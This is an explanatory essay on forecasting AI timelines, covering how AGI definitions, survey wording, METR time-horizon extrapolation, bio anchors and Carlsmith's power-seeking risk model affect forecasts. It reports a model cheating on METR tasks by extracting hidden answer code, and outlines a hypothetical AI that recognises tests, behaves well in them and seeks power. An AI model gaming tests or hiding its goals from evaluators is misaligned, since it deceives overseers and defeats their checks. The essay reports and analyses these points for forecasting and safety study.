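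| Powerful AI | Anthropic | Late 2026 or early 2027 | March 2025 |

The superhuman AI researcher appears to come before the automated coder, even though the coder should be easier to build. This is only because the coder forecast is seven months older.

Suppose that in 2028 an AI company has a system that does all its research without human help. The company keeps it secret, and running it costs twenty times as much as hiring people. The system is a superhuman AI researcher, but it isn't AGI by the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, because nobody can buy it and it costs too much. If it fails the robotics test, it also isn't Metaculus's first general AI system. Three forecasters who all expected this system could still give three different dates if each used a different definition.

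AI may also be able to do a job long before it actually does it. *My AI Opinions*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and gives it a 50% chance by 2034. The post separately gives only a 50% chance that AI will take less than ten years to actually do half of those jobs.

Even one person's record can mix answers to different questions. For example, Kokotajlo's apparent move from 2050 to 2030 during 2020 may partly reflect a change of question. The AI Futures Project estimated the 2050 date from the 40% chance he gave to human-level AI by 2040. The 2030 date comes from his remark that he put about 50% on a "point of no return" by then.

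Forecasts of loss of control are even vaguer. In November 2026 Lifland wrote that within 3 to 12 months humanity might no longer be in control of its future. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" replied, according to Mowshowitz, that some people use such phrases to mean human extinction, while others mean a gradual loss of power.

Forecasts are easier to compare when their definitions match. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, compares forecasts from researchers who were all predicting roughly the same thing: AI that can do most purely mental work better, faster and more cheaply than people. Any remaining disagreement is much more likely to be about AI than about definitions.

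### Every task or every occupation

The best evidence that wording matters comes from AI Impacts, which has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016 with nearly identical questions. One question is about "high-level machine intelligence", which AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* defines as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts tells participants to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service, and to think about feasibility rather than adoption. It also asks them when every occupation will be fully automatable.

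Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian financial news site, reports the latest survey, which AI Impacts published in September 2026. The researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance of machines doing every task by 2042, but a 50% chance of automating every occupation only by 2098. The earlier dates for occupations come from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance* (2017) and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which cover the 2016 and 2023 surveys.

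| Survey | Every task, 50% chance by | Every occupation, 50% chance by | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | about 2116 | about 55 years |
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

(The 2016 date for occupations is the median answer, 100 years, so that gap is only roughly comparable with the others.)

The gap is very hard to justify. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do every occupation too. Mowshowitz points out in *AI Impacts Survey* that the gap confused the researchers who ran the 2023 survey. After the latest survey they still had no clear explanation, though they thought the different definitions and question formats might account for part of it. Participants receive random subsets of the questions, so individuals need not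 have contradicted themselves.

The choice of question also affects how far researchers seem to have updated. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, their forecast moved 12 years earlier when the question was about tasks and 48 years earlier when it was about occupations.

Even specialists can misstate a question. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes the 2023 question about tasks as if it were about AI that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, which is a much easier milestone. Anyone who takes 2047 as the surveyed researchers' date for that easier milestone will think they are more sceptical than they are.

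### Fixed years or fixed probabilities

AI Impacts also varies how its surveys ask for forecasts. Some participants name the years by which they expect a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of the event. Others give the probability of the event by fixed dates. The two formats should produce the same curve, but people given fixed dates have tended to make later forecasts.

To get a single date, analysts fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines* that both steps involve judgement calls. The combined date can also hide disagreement. Suppose half the participants put 90% on arrival by 2042 and the other half put 10%. The average is 50%, so the combined date is 2042, though no participant put the probability at 50%.

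Forecasting questions also need to allow the answer "never". *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports a survey about whether AI systems will have experiences of their own. When asked how likely this was by given dates, the median AI researcher gave a 70% chance by 2100. When asked for the year by which the chance would reach a given probability, respondents couldn't choose "never", which the paper notes may have produced earlier dates. Someone who puts 30% on "never" thinks the chance will never exceed 70%, so any year she gives for 90% will be too early.

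A percentage can also be mistaken for a probability. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel what share of panelists would say, at the end of 2030, that AI most closely matched each of three scenarios. The average expert's answer for the fastest scenario was 23%, which the institute reported as a probability. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* discusses this mistake. A panelist who was sure that 23 out of 100 colleagues would choose the fastest scenario would answer 23%, even if she thought it had almost no chance of being the majority's choice. The institute later corrected its wording. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) also complained that the slowest scenario already described something close to AGI, which left sceptics without a suitable answer.

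### Conditions that drop out

Some forecasts apply only if something else happens, and people often leave out the condition when they repeat them. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2050 date for AGI is an example. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050.

The chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore not 50%. Of 100 imaginary futures, 80 contain AGI before 2100, and in half of those it arrives by 2050. That makes 40 futures, or 40%. The experts' other dates need the same correction:

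| By | If AGI comes before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The overall chance reaches 50% around 2057, so dropping the condition makes the median about seven years too early. These figures are approximate because the expert who gave the median probability may not have given the median date.

The AI Futures Project's forecasts of November 2026 assume a different condition, that there is no "substantial deliberate slowdown". Suppose a forecaster gives the superhuman AI researcher a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 without a slowdown and 10% with one, and thinks a slowdown is 30% likely. Her overall probability is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10%, or 45%. She can therefore say that it will probably arrive by then if there is no slowdown, but that overall it probably won't. "Substantial" also needs a definition, or she could blame a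 wrong forecast on any short pause.

### The "delayed" forecast of AI 2027

Early in 2026 the AI Futures Project's new model made the news. The Guardian reported that Kokotajlo, a leading AI expert, "delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity", and the Daily Mirror promised to tell readers "exactly how long is left".

The newspapers had compared the old mode with the date the new model produces when every input has its median value. That date is not the model's median date and can be far from it. Suppose a project has two independent steps, each with a 60% chance of taking one year and a 40% chance of taking ten. The median for each step is one year, so a model that uses the medians gives a total of two years. But the chance that both steps take one year is only 36%, so the median total is 11 years.

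The number came from Lifland's inputs, which the group's website used by default, but four newspapers presented it as Kokotajlo's view. The group has since made Kokotajlo's inputs the default.

The Guardian, the Daily Mirror and the business magazine Inc also mistook a scenario for a prediction, implying that the group had been confident AGI or a similar milestone would arrive in 2027. A scenario has to put its events in some year, and even the most likely year may have only a 20% chance. The group replied that it had never been confident about 2027 and added a paragraph to AI 2027's foreword to make this clearer. It still thought AGI might come soon and that nobody could confidently name the year.

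The newspapers were right that Kokotajlo's forecast had moved later, but it was a forecast of AGI, not of the end of humanity.

### Writing a question that someone can settle

A vague forecasting question can take a lot of work to make precise. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027*, written in late 2025 at Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, tries to make Anthropic's prediction testable. It was unclear exactly which abilities "powerful AI" required. The probability was also unclear, because "we expect" suggests more than 50%, while "could" might mean 25%.

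Precision alone isn't enough. Amodei had also predicted that AI would write 90% of code by some time between June and September 2025. Anyone with the right records could count the lines, but the count would be a poor measure of useful work. Redwood Research notes that Anthropic employees reported a speed-up of only 20% to 40% when AI was probably already writing most of the code they kept.

A forecaster can avoid most of these problems with a few checks:

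- State what the AI must do, how reliably, at what cost, and compared with which people.
- Say whether it counts if the AI exists only inside a company, or if nobody uses it yet.
- Give the deadline as a day.
- Name who will decide, what evidence they will use, and when.
- Write down any condition, and say what happens to the question if it fails.
- Ask for a probability, and allow "never" as an answer when asking for a date.
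- Try the wording on an awkward case, such as a secret system that does only half of what the definition lists.

Here is the question in its vague form:

> Will powerful AI arrive by early 2027?

Redwood Research suggests treating Anthropic's prediction as false if AI is obviously incapable of certain kinds of work by the start of July 2027. The easiest to judge is AI research itself. A new version could use that test:

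> On 1 July 2027, will Anthropic have an AI system, released or not, that can carry on the company's AI research without human help at least as fast as its human researchers could? Three outside researchers, named in advance and with access to the company, will decide by majority vote by 31 December 2027. If Anthropic refuses them access, the question is void. If a deliberate slowdown prevents the system from being built, the answer is no.

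The new question leaves out biology and every other science, and the answer is still no if a rival company builds such a system first. But forecasters can be scored on it. If the answer is no, a forecast of 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25, and a forecast of 6% gets 0.0036.

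## Extrapolating a trend and the ways it misleads

Once a forecaster has settled on a question, the simplest way to answer it is to extend the trend in past results. The 2022 tournament showed that this method is hard to beat. But the forecaster still has to choose which results to include, what scale to plot them on and what to measure, and each choice can move a date by a year or more. METR's time horizon is a good case to study because so many forecasts rely on it. The AI Futures Project admits that the metric has flaws but considers it the best single piece of evidence for predicting when AI will automate coding.

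### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page with the group's latest results, explains the method. METR hires skilled people to attempt most of its tasks, which mainly come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A task's length is the average time taken by those who succeed. An AI model then attempts each task six times. METR fits an S-shaped curve to show how the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and finds the task length at which that chance is 50% or 80%.

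A model's time horizon depends heavily on whether it is measured at 50% or 80% success. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%. These two points determine the whole curve relating success to task length. Each doubling of length divides the odds of success by about 1.5, so the model would still have about a one in three chance on a 16-hour task.

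A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person two hours, and the AI usually works several times faster. It doesn't have an even chance of success on every such task. On tasks close to GPT-5's horizon, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### How the starting year changes the answer

Suppose a forecaster wants to know when the 50% horizon will reach a month of work, about 167 hours. She starts from 16 hours because METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more in May 2026. Reaching 167 hours would take about 3.4 doublings. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives three doubling times, depending on how far back the data go.

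| Models included | Doubling time | Time to reach 167 hours | Date, from May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 22 months | March 2028 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 15 months | Summer 2027 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 10 months | March 2027 |

The first and last dates are a year apart, though both come from the same chart. The long window has more data, but its early models worked very differently from current ones. The short window covers the methods now in use, but it has so few models that one or two unusual results can change the slope of the trend line. Even within one window, the estimate is uncertain. METR's 95% range for the doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, which gives 12 to 18 months in this calculation.

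The choice of tasks also affects the slope. In January 2026 METR enlarged its set from 170 to 228 tasks and corrected some of the old ones. The horizon of the original GPT-4 fell from 5.4 to 3.5 minutes and GPT-5's rose from 138 to 214 minutes, though neither model had changed. The models came out 29 months apart, so the horizon doubled about every 6.2 months between them on the old set and about every 4.9 months on the new one. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty.

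A small change in the doubling time matters most when the target is far away. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo had cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland had cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo had also lowered the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years of work to one. The best model's 80% horizon was then about 70 minutes, and reaching a 2,000-hour working year from there takes 10.7 doublings. At a constant pace, cutting the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 means reaching that horizon 16 months sooner. Cutting the target by two thirds brings the automated coder forward by only about another six months. These changes and a few others moved Lifland's median for the automated coder from early 2032 to mid-2030.

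### Misreading the scale

Todd blames some of his slow forecasts on expecting benchmark scores to rise by the same number of points each year, so that a score that went from 2% to 4% in one year would reach 6% the next. He now treats a rise from 2% to 4% as equal to one from 10% to 20%, because both double the score.

A score can't keep doubling, since 64% would become 128%. A better rule for the whole range is to double the odds each year, meaning correct answers divided by wrong ones. A score of 4% then becomes 8%, 14%, 25%, 40%, 57%, 73%, 84% and 91% over the next eight years. Adding two points a year would take more than forty years to reach 90%. The two methods are hard to tell apart after the first year, when they predict 8% and 6%.

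Time horizons have a similar problem, even though forecasters usually plot them on a scale where each doubling is an equal step. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

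Any trend that starts with GPT-4 includes the easy stretch, because GPT-4 had a horizon of only 3.5 minutes. A forecaster can avoid that stretch by starting with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 with a horizon of 60 minutes. Nine months later, Claude Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes. That is 2.4 doublings, or one about every 113 days, which is slower than METR's 89 days but much faster than 196 days. A trend based on two models is weak, so the 113-day figure is only a check on the other estimates.

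### Expecting the trend to bend

Todd's early forecasts proved too slow, and they partly allowed for the possibility that the fast trend was a lucky streak that had to end. A forecast of a slowdown is better if it gives a cause. For example, *METR Time Horizons*, a blog post from early 2026, attributes the fast trend to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful answers. Companies could increase their spending on it very quickly while it was a small part of their budgets, but once it is a large part, that spending can't grow much faster than the budget itself. The post therefore forecasts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, and one of its trend lines goes back to seven-month doublings by the end of 2026.

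The argument is plausible, but the slowdown has not clearly appeared yet. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review coverage, reports that some abilities were still growing exponentially in November 2026.

Other forecasters expect the curve to steepen as AI speeds up AI research. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), posted on the forum LessWrong in August 2025, gave GPT-5's horizon at 80% success as 25 minutes. A reader replied that this was strong evidence against AI 2027, whose steepening curve reached four hours by the end of the year. The reader was right about 2025, because Claude Opus 4.5 ended the year at 27 minutes, about a ninth of the forecast. But by May 2026 METR had measured 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, and the curve looked only a little late.

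METR compared several trend curves using models released up to March 2025. Steady exponential growth fitted much better than a straight line or a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. METR also rejected a curve that levels off, because growth had shown no sign of slowing and tiny changes in the data would give very different ceilings. These comparisons support a constant doubling time as the default, but they don't rule out a later change in the growth rate.

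Whether the trend has already bent depends partly on which models a forecaster plots. Zvi Mowshowitz writes that, on a general index of ability, public models alone could fit a steady pace with one jump at Claude Mythos. Adding the unreleased models from METR's report on Anthropic makes the trend steeper.

In a discussion on Astral Codex Ten, one participant suggested, as a naive starting point, giving equal chances to progress slower than the trend, on it and faster than it. Another objected that this ignored the chance of a funding collapse or a technical dead end, which could delay progress by decades. To account for both points in the example above, a forecaster might put 15% on a collapse and divide the other 85% among the three doubling times. The chance of a one-month horizon by March 2028 would then fall from 100% to about 85%.

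### When a test runs out of hard tasks

A test can't accurately measure a model that solves nearly everything in it. On an ordinary benchmark, the score stays near 100% and progress seems to stop. A time horizon, the task length at which a model is estimated to succeed 50% of the time, has no maximum, so progress can instead seem to speed up. If the model succeeds on most of the longest tasks, the estimate lies beyond the range of the test and depends heavily on a few failures.

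METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes the enlarged set of tasks as nearly saturated, and METR now labels any measurement above 16 hours as unreliable. Only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. METR had timed people on just five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had to estimate how long the rest take.

The effect was already visible with Claude Opus 4.6. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports an estimate of 12 hours for that model, with a range of 5 to 66 hours. The top of that range is 13 times the bottom, a larger ratio than that of a month of work to 16 hours. Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration in early 2026 might be a statistical artefact.

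Near the ceiling, scoring decisions also have a large effect on the measured horizon. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours under an intermediate treatment, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that METR considers none of these figures reliable.

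A forecaster who used the lowest figure and a doubling time of 89 days would expect a one-month horizon in about 11 months. A forecaster who used the highest figure would think the one-month horizon had already arrived. METR did not believe the model was far ahead of its rivals.

METR has since turned to other measurements. In September, METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks aimed at AI research, including a restricted version of a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Another measure based on that contest, the "expenditure horizon", is the budget at which a person and an AI achieve the same improvement. On smaller budgets, the AI achieves more. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR estimated human work at about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, and that the six AI models it tested had expenditure horizons between $0 and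 $3,300. At METR's assumed wage of $150 an hour, $3,300 would pay for only 22 hours of human work.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. One task was to design a new test for AI. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff judged none of the models' designs useful, although Claude Opus 5.5 and other new models reached "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The exponential trend comes from tasks whose answers a computer can check, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on tasks without such answers to remain hard to establish.

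METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot study in which each participant had eight hours to make a model-training program run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, randomly assigned. With Fable 5, people took about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight hours with Opus 4.6, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast. This method doesn't need longer and longer tasks, but a single program is a narrow basis for a trend.

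### Treating benchmark success as real work

METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. They come with clear instructions, require no cooperation and have answers that a computer can score. The people hired to do them also start with no background knowledge, so METR compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new employee or a freelancer. METR found that AI did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the quality of the whole result.

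In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin thinks these problems, along with a small and biased sample of human testers, make the graph almost useless for judging whether AI will replace knowledge workers. That is too strong a criticism of the trend. If the human times were all three times too long, every horizon would be too, but the doubling time would be the same. The trend would be wrong only if the error differed between short and long tasks, which may well be the case, since METR had to estimate the human times for most of the long ones.

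The best evidence on real work comes from inside AI companies. In November 2026 the writer Ramez Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, used data that OpenAI and Google had published about their own staff's use of AI. He found that AI could handle tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI with 80% success. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Naam compared these figures with the horizons that the models' general capability scores would predict on METR's tasks. The predicted horizons were about six hours for Google, 41 times as long as Naam's figure, and about nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times as long.

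Some of this gap comes from how each side counts human time. Naam mentions an estimate that an expert who knows the field might be up to ten times faster than METR's testers. If experts were a full ten times faster, the gap at OpenAI would shrink from 33 to about 3.3.

Even a 33-fold gap is only about five doublings, so at four months per doubling, real work would trail the benchmark trend by about 20 months. That would matter a lot to anyone planning for 2027, but it would not mean that progress had stalled. Naam's more important claim is therefore that the gap is growing. He found that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than either METR's trend or AI 2027 would predict.

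OpenAI's November data can also support a faster trend. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on a Russian technology site, reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of short research tasks on their own.

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

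Fitting METR's type of curve to each pair of numbers gives a rough time horizon. At 50% success, the horizon rises from about 50 minutes to 2 hours 15 minutes, which is a doubling every five months if the latest data are from October. At 80% success, it rises only from 13 minutes to 16. Naam's slow trend and the faster one can therefore both be right, because the agents became much better at long tasks they used to fail but hardly more dependable on short ones. A curve fitted to two points is crude, and data on tasks shorter than two hours would give a better 80% figure.

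The same thing happened on METR's benchmark in late 2025. Between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon doubled while the 80% horizon rose by two minutes. Within about half a year, the 80% horizon had passed three hours. So four slow months at OpenAI are weak evidence of a lasting slowdown.

The mix of tasks may also have changed. OpenAI warns that its staff may assign different work as the agents improve. If staff hand over harder tasks, the figures understate progress, and if they learn to choose tasks that suit the agents, the figures overstate it. Success also varies widely by type of work. The agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

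Naam's data are strong evidence that METR's horizon is not the length of job a company can safely hand to AI today, but weaker evidence about how fast that length will grow. A forecaster who cares about dependable work should start from the company figures and use METR's doubling time as one of several possible growth rates.

### Reasoning from the difficulty of the task

When current AI can't do a task at all, there is no trend to extend. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, argues that forecasters should then ask how hard the task is in principle. He accepts that extrapolation is often better for tasks that AI already does passably, but he objects that it leads people to imagine future AI as a better version of today's.

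Erdil gives several examples. In an influential 2013 economics paper, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne assumed that computers could only do tasks for which a programmer could write out the rules. A few years later, when AI was mostly good at prediction, a popular book described it as a technology for lowering the cost of prediction. In 2016 the AI researcher Andrew Ng published a table of what AI could do, which left out programming, answering questions and mathematics. Erdil also criticizes the economist Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate that AI would add about 0.7% to economic output over ten years. Acemoglu started from the 20% of work, measured by wages, that language models could affect, and assumed that automating 23% of it would be profitable. Erdil thinks this is reasonable for slightly better language models but leaves out everything else AI will learn to do in those ten years.

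His alternative starts with the human brain, which proves that a machine with the brain's resources can do any mental task a person can. He estimates that the brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, or about 10^24 over thirty years of learning. AI companies already have that much computing power and, for most tasks, as much data as a person sees, but they lack a learning method as good as the brain's.

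Nobody knows how much computing it will take to find a learning method as good as the human brain's. Erdil estimates that developers have used between 10^26 and 10^30 operations so far, and takes 10^45 as an upper limit on what evolution could have used. He treats every tenfold increase in that range as equally likely to be enough. If the total grows a thousandfold by 2030, developers will cover three of the 15 to 19 tenfold steps, which gives them a 16% to 20% chance of success. He halves this because the model may be wrong, and gets about 10% for human-level AI by 2030. He thinks the real chance is significantly higher, because developers can make up for a worse learning method with more computing power.

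This method can produce a forecast where extrapolation can't, but the result depends heavily on the assumed range. Someone who thought evolution was wasteful and set the limit at 10^36 could get 50% before halving. No results from 2025 or 2026 could show directly which limit is right.

Erdil's approach is better for predicting the order in which abilities will arrive. He expected scientific reasoning to be easier for AI than seeing and moving, because evolution has had little time to make people efficient at science. Since then, AI has progressed rapidly in mathematics while robotics has lagged, which fits that prediction. The recent trend is still the better guide to next year's programming scores.

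### One wrong parameter in the bio anchors report

The best-known forecast based on the brain is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, usually called "bio anchors". Cotra used biological quantities, such as the computing done by a brain over a lifetime, to estimate how much computing it would take to train an AI that could transform the economy. She then estimated when somebody could afford to train one, as chips got cheaper, budgets grew and algorithms improved. Her median estimate was around 2050.

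Better algorithms let developers get the same result with less computing, and Cotra greatly underestimated how quickly this would happen. An error in a growth rate compounds every year. Suppose, using invented numbers, that training such an AI takes 10 billion times more effective computing than is available today. If the computing that companies can buy doubles every year and algorithms become 1.3 times more efficient, effective computing multiplies by 2.6 each year and the wait is 24 years. If algorithms instead become three times more efficient each year, effective computing multiplies by six and the wait is 13 years, even though the biological part of the forecast is the same.

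Readers of Astral Codex Ten disagreed about what this error shows. One suggested that social pressure had more or less fixed the answer in advance, so that if Cotra had made a higher estimate of algorithmic progress, she would have adjusted something else until the date sounded respectable again. The reader attributed this to the motivated thinking that most people do, not to deceit. As evidence, the reader noted that she later moved her forecast in the same direction as opinion around her, and that she attributed the change mostly to more thought and discussion, not to events.

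The post's author replied that only one study of algorithmic progress existed when Cotra wrote, so she had little room to choose a different number. She had admitted rounding it down, but rounding it up would still have given a date that was much too late. The critic answered that Cotra could have reached an earlier date in other ways, since her later revision included about five changes that shortened her timeline, and none of them was simply a higher rate of algorithmic progress.

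The single study explains well why the parameter was wrong, but not why the other choices also favored a later date. Still, her later change of direction is weak evidence of social pressure. If her first forecast was too late and people around her were also learning that AI was moving faster, an honest correction would have changed her forecast in the same way.

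## Building one's own model of alignment timelines and risks

Cotra's report gave too late a date, but readers could find the parameter responsible and replace it. A forecaster who goes by feeling alone can't correct her forecast this way, which is a good reason to build her own model, even a crude one. With a model, she can also see which part of her forecast someone disagrees with. This matters most for alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend. Forecasters have no trend line that shows when researchers will solve alignment, or how likely a misaligned system is to cause a disaster.

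### Splitting a claim into smaller ones

In *How I Formed My Own Views About AI Safety*, Neel Nanda writes that the advice to think for himself nearly made him give up on the field. He thought this meant working out, alone and before he graduated, which of many conflicting research programmes was right. By the time he wrote the post, he was a researcher at Anthropic and had come to see an inside view as a matter of degree. In his view, people start by taking nearly everything on trust and gradually replace pieces of it with reasons they understand.

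In a later post, Nanda turned this into a method of splitting a broad claim into sub-claims, then splitting those. Here is one claim split three times, following only one sub-claim each time.

- Working now to reduce the risk of catastrophe from AGI is worthwhile.
  - AGI will probably arrive within 50 years.
  - By default, AGI will probably want something that leads to catastrophe.
    - Training can give a system a different goal from the one its developers intended.
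    - A system with such a goal would seek power, because power helps with almost any goal.
    - Developers would fail to notice before releasing it.
      - The system could tell a test from real use.
      - It would have a reason to behave well in tests.
      - Developers could not discover its goal by examining its internal workings.
  - If AGI wants such a thing, it will probably succeed.
  - People can do things today that make this less likely.

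The first round is Nanda's own example, and the other two are illustrations. Two people who disagree about the top line can do little except repeat themselves. The claims further down are narrow enough to investigate. For instance, researchers can check whether a model behaves differently when its instructions contain hints of a test. If it doesn't, there is less support for the claim that developers would miss a dangerous goal, and for the claims above it.

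Every model rests partly on claims that its owner takes on trust. Nanda gives the example of someone who starts with "nature produced intelligence, so people can too" and later uses the bio anchors method to forecast human-level AI in about 30 years. The new view is far more detailed, but this person still believes that computing power is the main obstacle partly because many clever people think so, and may have repeated Cotra's error about algorithms. Someone who has noted which beliefs came from other people will know what to change when somebody finds the error.

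### Understanding a view before judging it

Most of the material for a tree comes from other people's arguments. Nanda advises readers to understand an argument fully before deciding whether it is right. People who try to do both at once tend to accept whatever sounds obvious, or dismiss a strange idea before seeing its best points. A reader who doubts a step can write it down as an assumption, grant it for the moment and see what follows.

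Nanda suggests that a forecaster check her understanding of someone's view by summarising it to them and asking what is wrong or missing. Correcting a summary is much easier than teaching from scratch, and she will soon notice which parts of the argument she can't explain in her own words. He also recommends asking about cruxes, the claims that would change the other person's mind if they proved false. Some researchers choose a problem because they enjoy it, not because they think it matters most, and a forecaster can learn little about AI risk from that choice.

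To judge an argument, Nanda suggests picking a doubtful sub-claim, setting a five-minute timer, writing down as many counter-arguments as possible, and then discarding the bad ones. He thinks this is also worth doing for claims that seem safe.

Anything that still makes no sense should stay in the tree, labeled as not yet understood. Nanda describes a person who sees that AGI would come soon if AI keeps improving predictably with more computing power, but can't tell why people expect that improvement to continue. Suppose she would put AGI by 2032 at 60% if the improvement continues and 10% if it stops, and can only place the chance of it continuing between 40% and 80%. Her overall probability is then between 30% and 50%. She can judge from the width of that range how much she could gain by studying this one claim.

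### What an inside view is for

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, agreed in a reply to Nanda that the tree is a good measure of how detailed a view is, since you can see how far someone gets before relying on another person's word. He was less sure that splitting claims is a good way to build a view, because the hard part is finding the right split. A beginner's first two levels will probably be bad. Even experienced people split questions differently, as Shah and a colleague did with the question of why anyone should work on AI safety.

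Shah also disagreed with Nanda about the purpose of inside views. Nanda had presented them mainly as a way to reach true beliefs. Shah doubted that they were very good for that, because a majority vote among five leading researchers would probably be right more often. He thought their chief use was to make research better. He imagined an expert, Alice, who recommends working on robustness (making AI behave reliably in unfamiliar situations), and a newcomer, Bob, who thinks it over and prefers to study how to stop AI from causing large side effects. If Bob had to bet on which of them was right, he should bet on Alice. But because he doesn't share the detailed picture behind her advice, he might have a 1% chance of making useful progress on robustness and a 50% chance on his own idea. He should therefore follow his own idea unless robustness is 50 times as valuable.

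Nanda largely agreed, and said he had been writing partly for people in policy and operations, or people still deciding whether to join the field. Shah thought these readers needed only to understand the arguments well enough to respond sensibly to new questions.

A forecaster's job is closer to placing the bet than to doing Bob's research. She wants the most accurate probability, so the forecast she publishes should draw on other people's beliefs as well as her own model. But without a model, she would find it hard to tell which news should change her mind.

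### Putting numbers on a tree

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) gives a probability for each step of an argument that misaligned AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He defines an existential catastrophe, roughly, as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures humanity could realistically have. The argument concerns what he calls APS systems, which outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or military strategy. These systems also make plans and understand what they could gain from power over people.

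In the table, each of his probabilities assumes that the premises above it are true. The other columns are simple arithmetic on his numbers.

| Premise | Carlsmith's probability | Total risk if this is 20 points lower | Total risk if this is certain | Risk remaining once this and all earlier premises have come true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People can build APS systems at an acceptable cost | 65% | 3.6% | 7.9% | 8% |
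| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 3.9% | 6.4% | 10% |
| Safe APS systems are much harder to build than ones that seek power but still look attractive to use | 40% | 2.6% | 12.8% | 25% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 3.6% | 7.9% | 38% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 2.6% | 12.8% | 95% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 4.1% | 5.4% | 100% |

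Multiplying the six probabilities gives 5.1%, which Carlsmith reported as about 5%. The two premises at 40% matter most, because they have the most room to rise. Someone who put both at 80% and agreed with him about everything else would get 21%.

His reasons for those two numbers are therefore the ones to examine. He expected that making a system that would never seek power would be very hard, because developers select systems for their behavior and don't directly control their goals. But he thought that training strongly against power-seeking might greatly reduce the problem, and that ordinary testing would reveal many failures. On the loss of human power, he noted that $1 trillion in damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is still very far from the end of human control.

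APS systems by 2070 look much more likely in late 2026 than they did in 2021, but increasing that premise from 65% to 95% raises the overall estimate only from 5.1% to 7.5%. News about timelines can move the estimate further only by changing the other premises, for example if a forecaster thinks that faster progress leaves too little time to make the systems safe.

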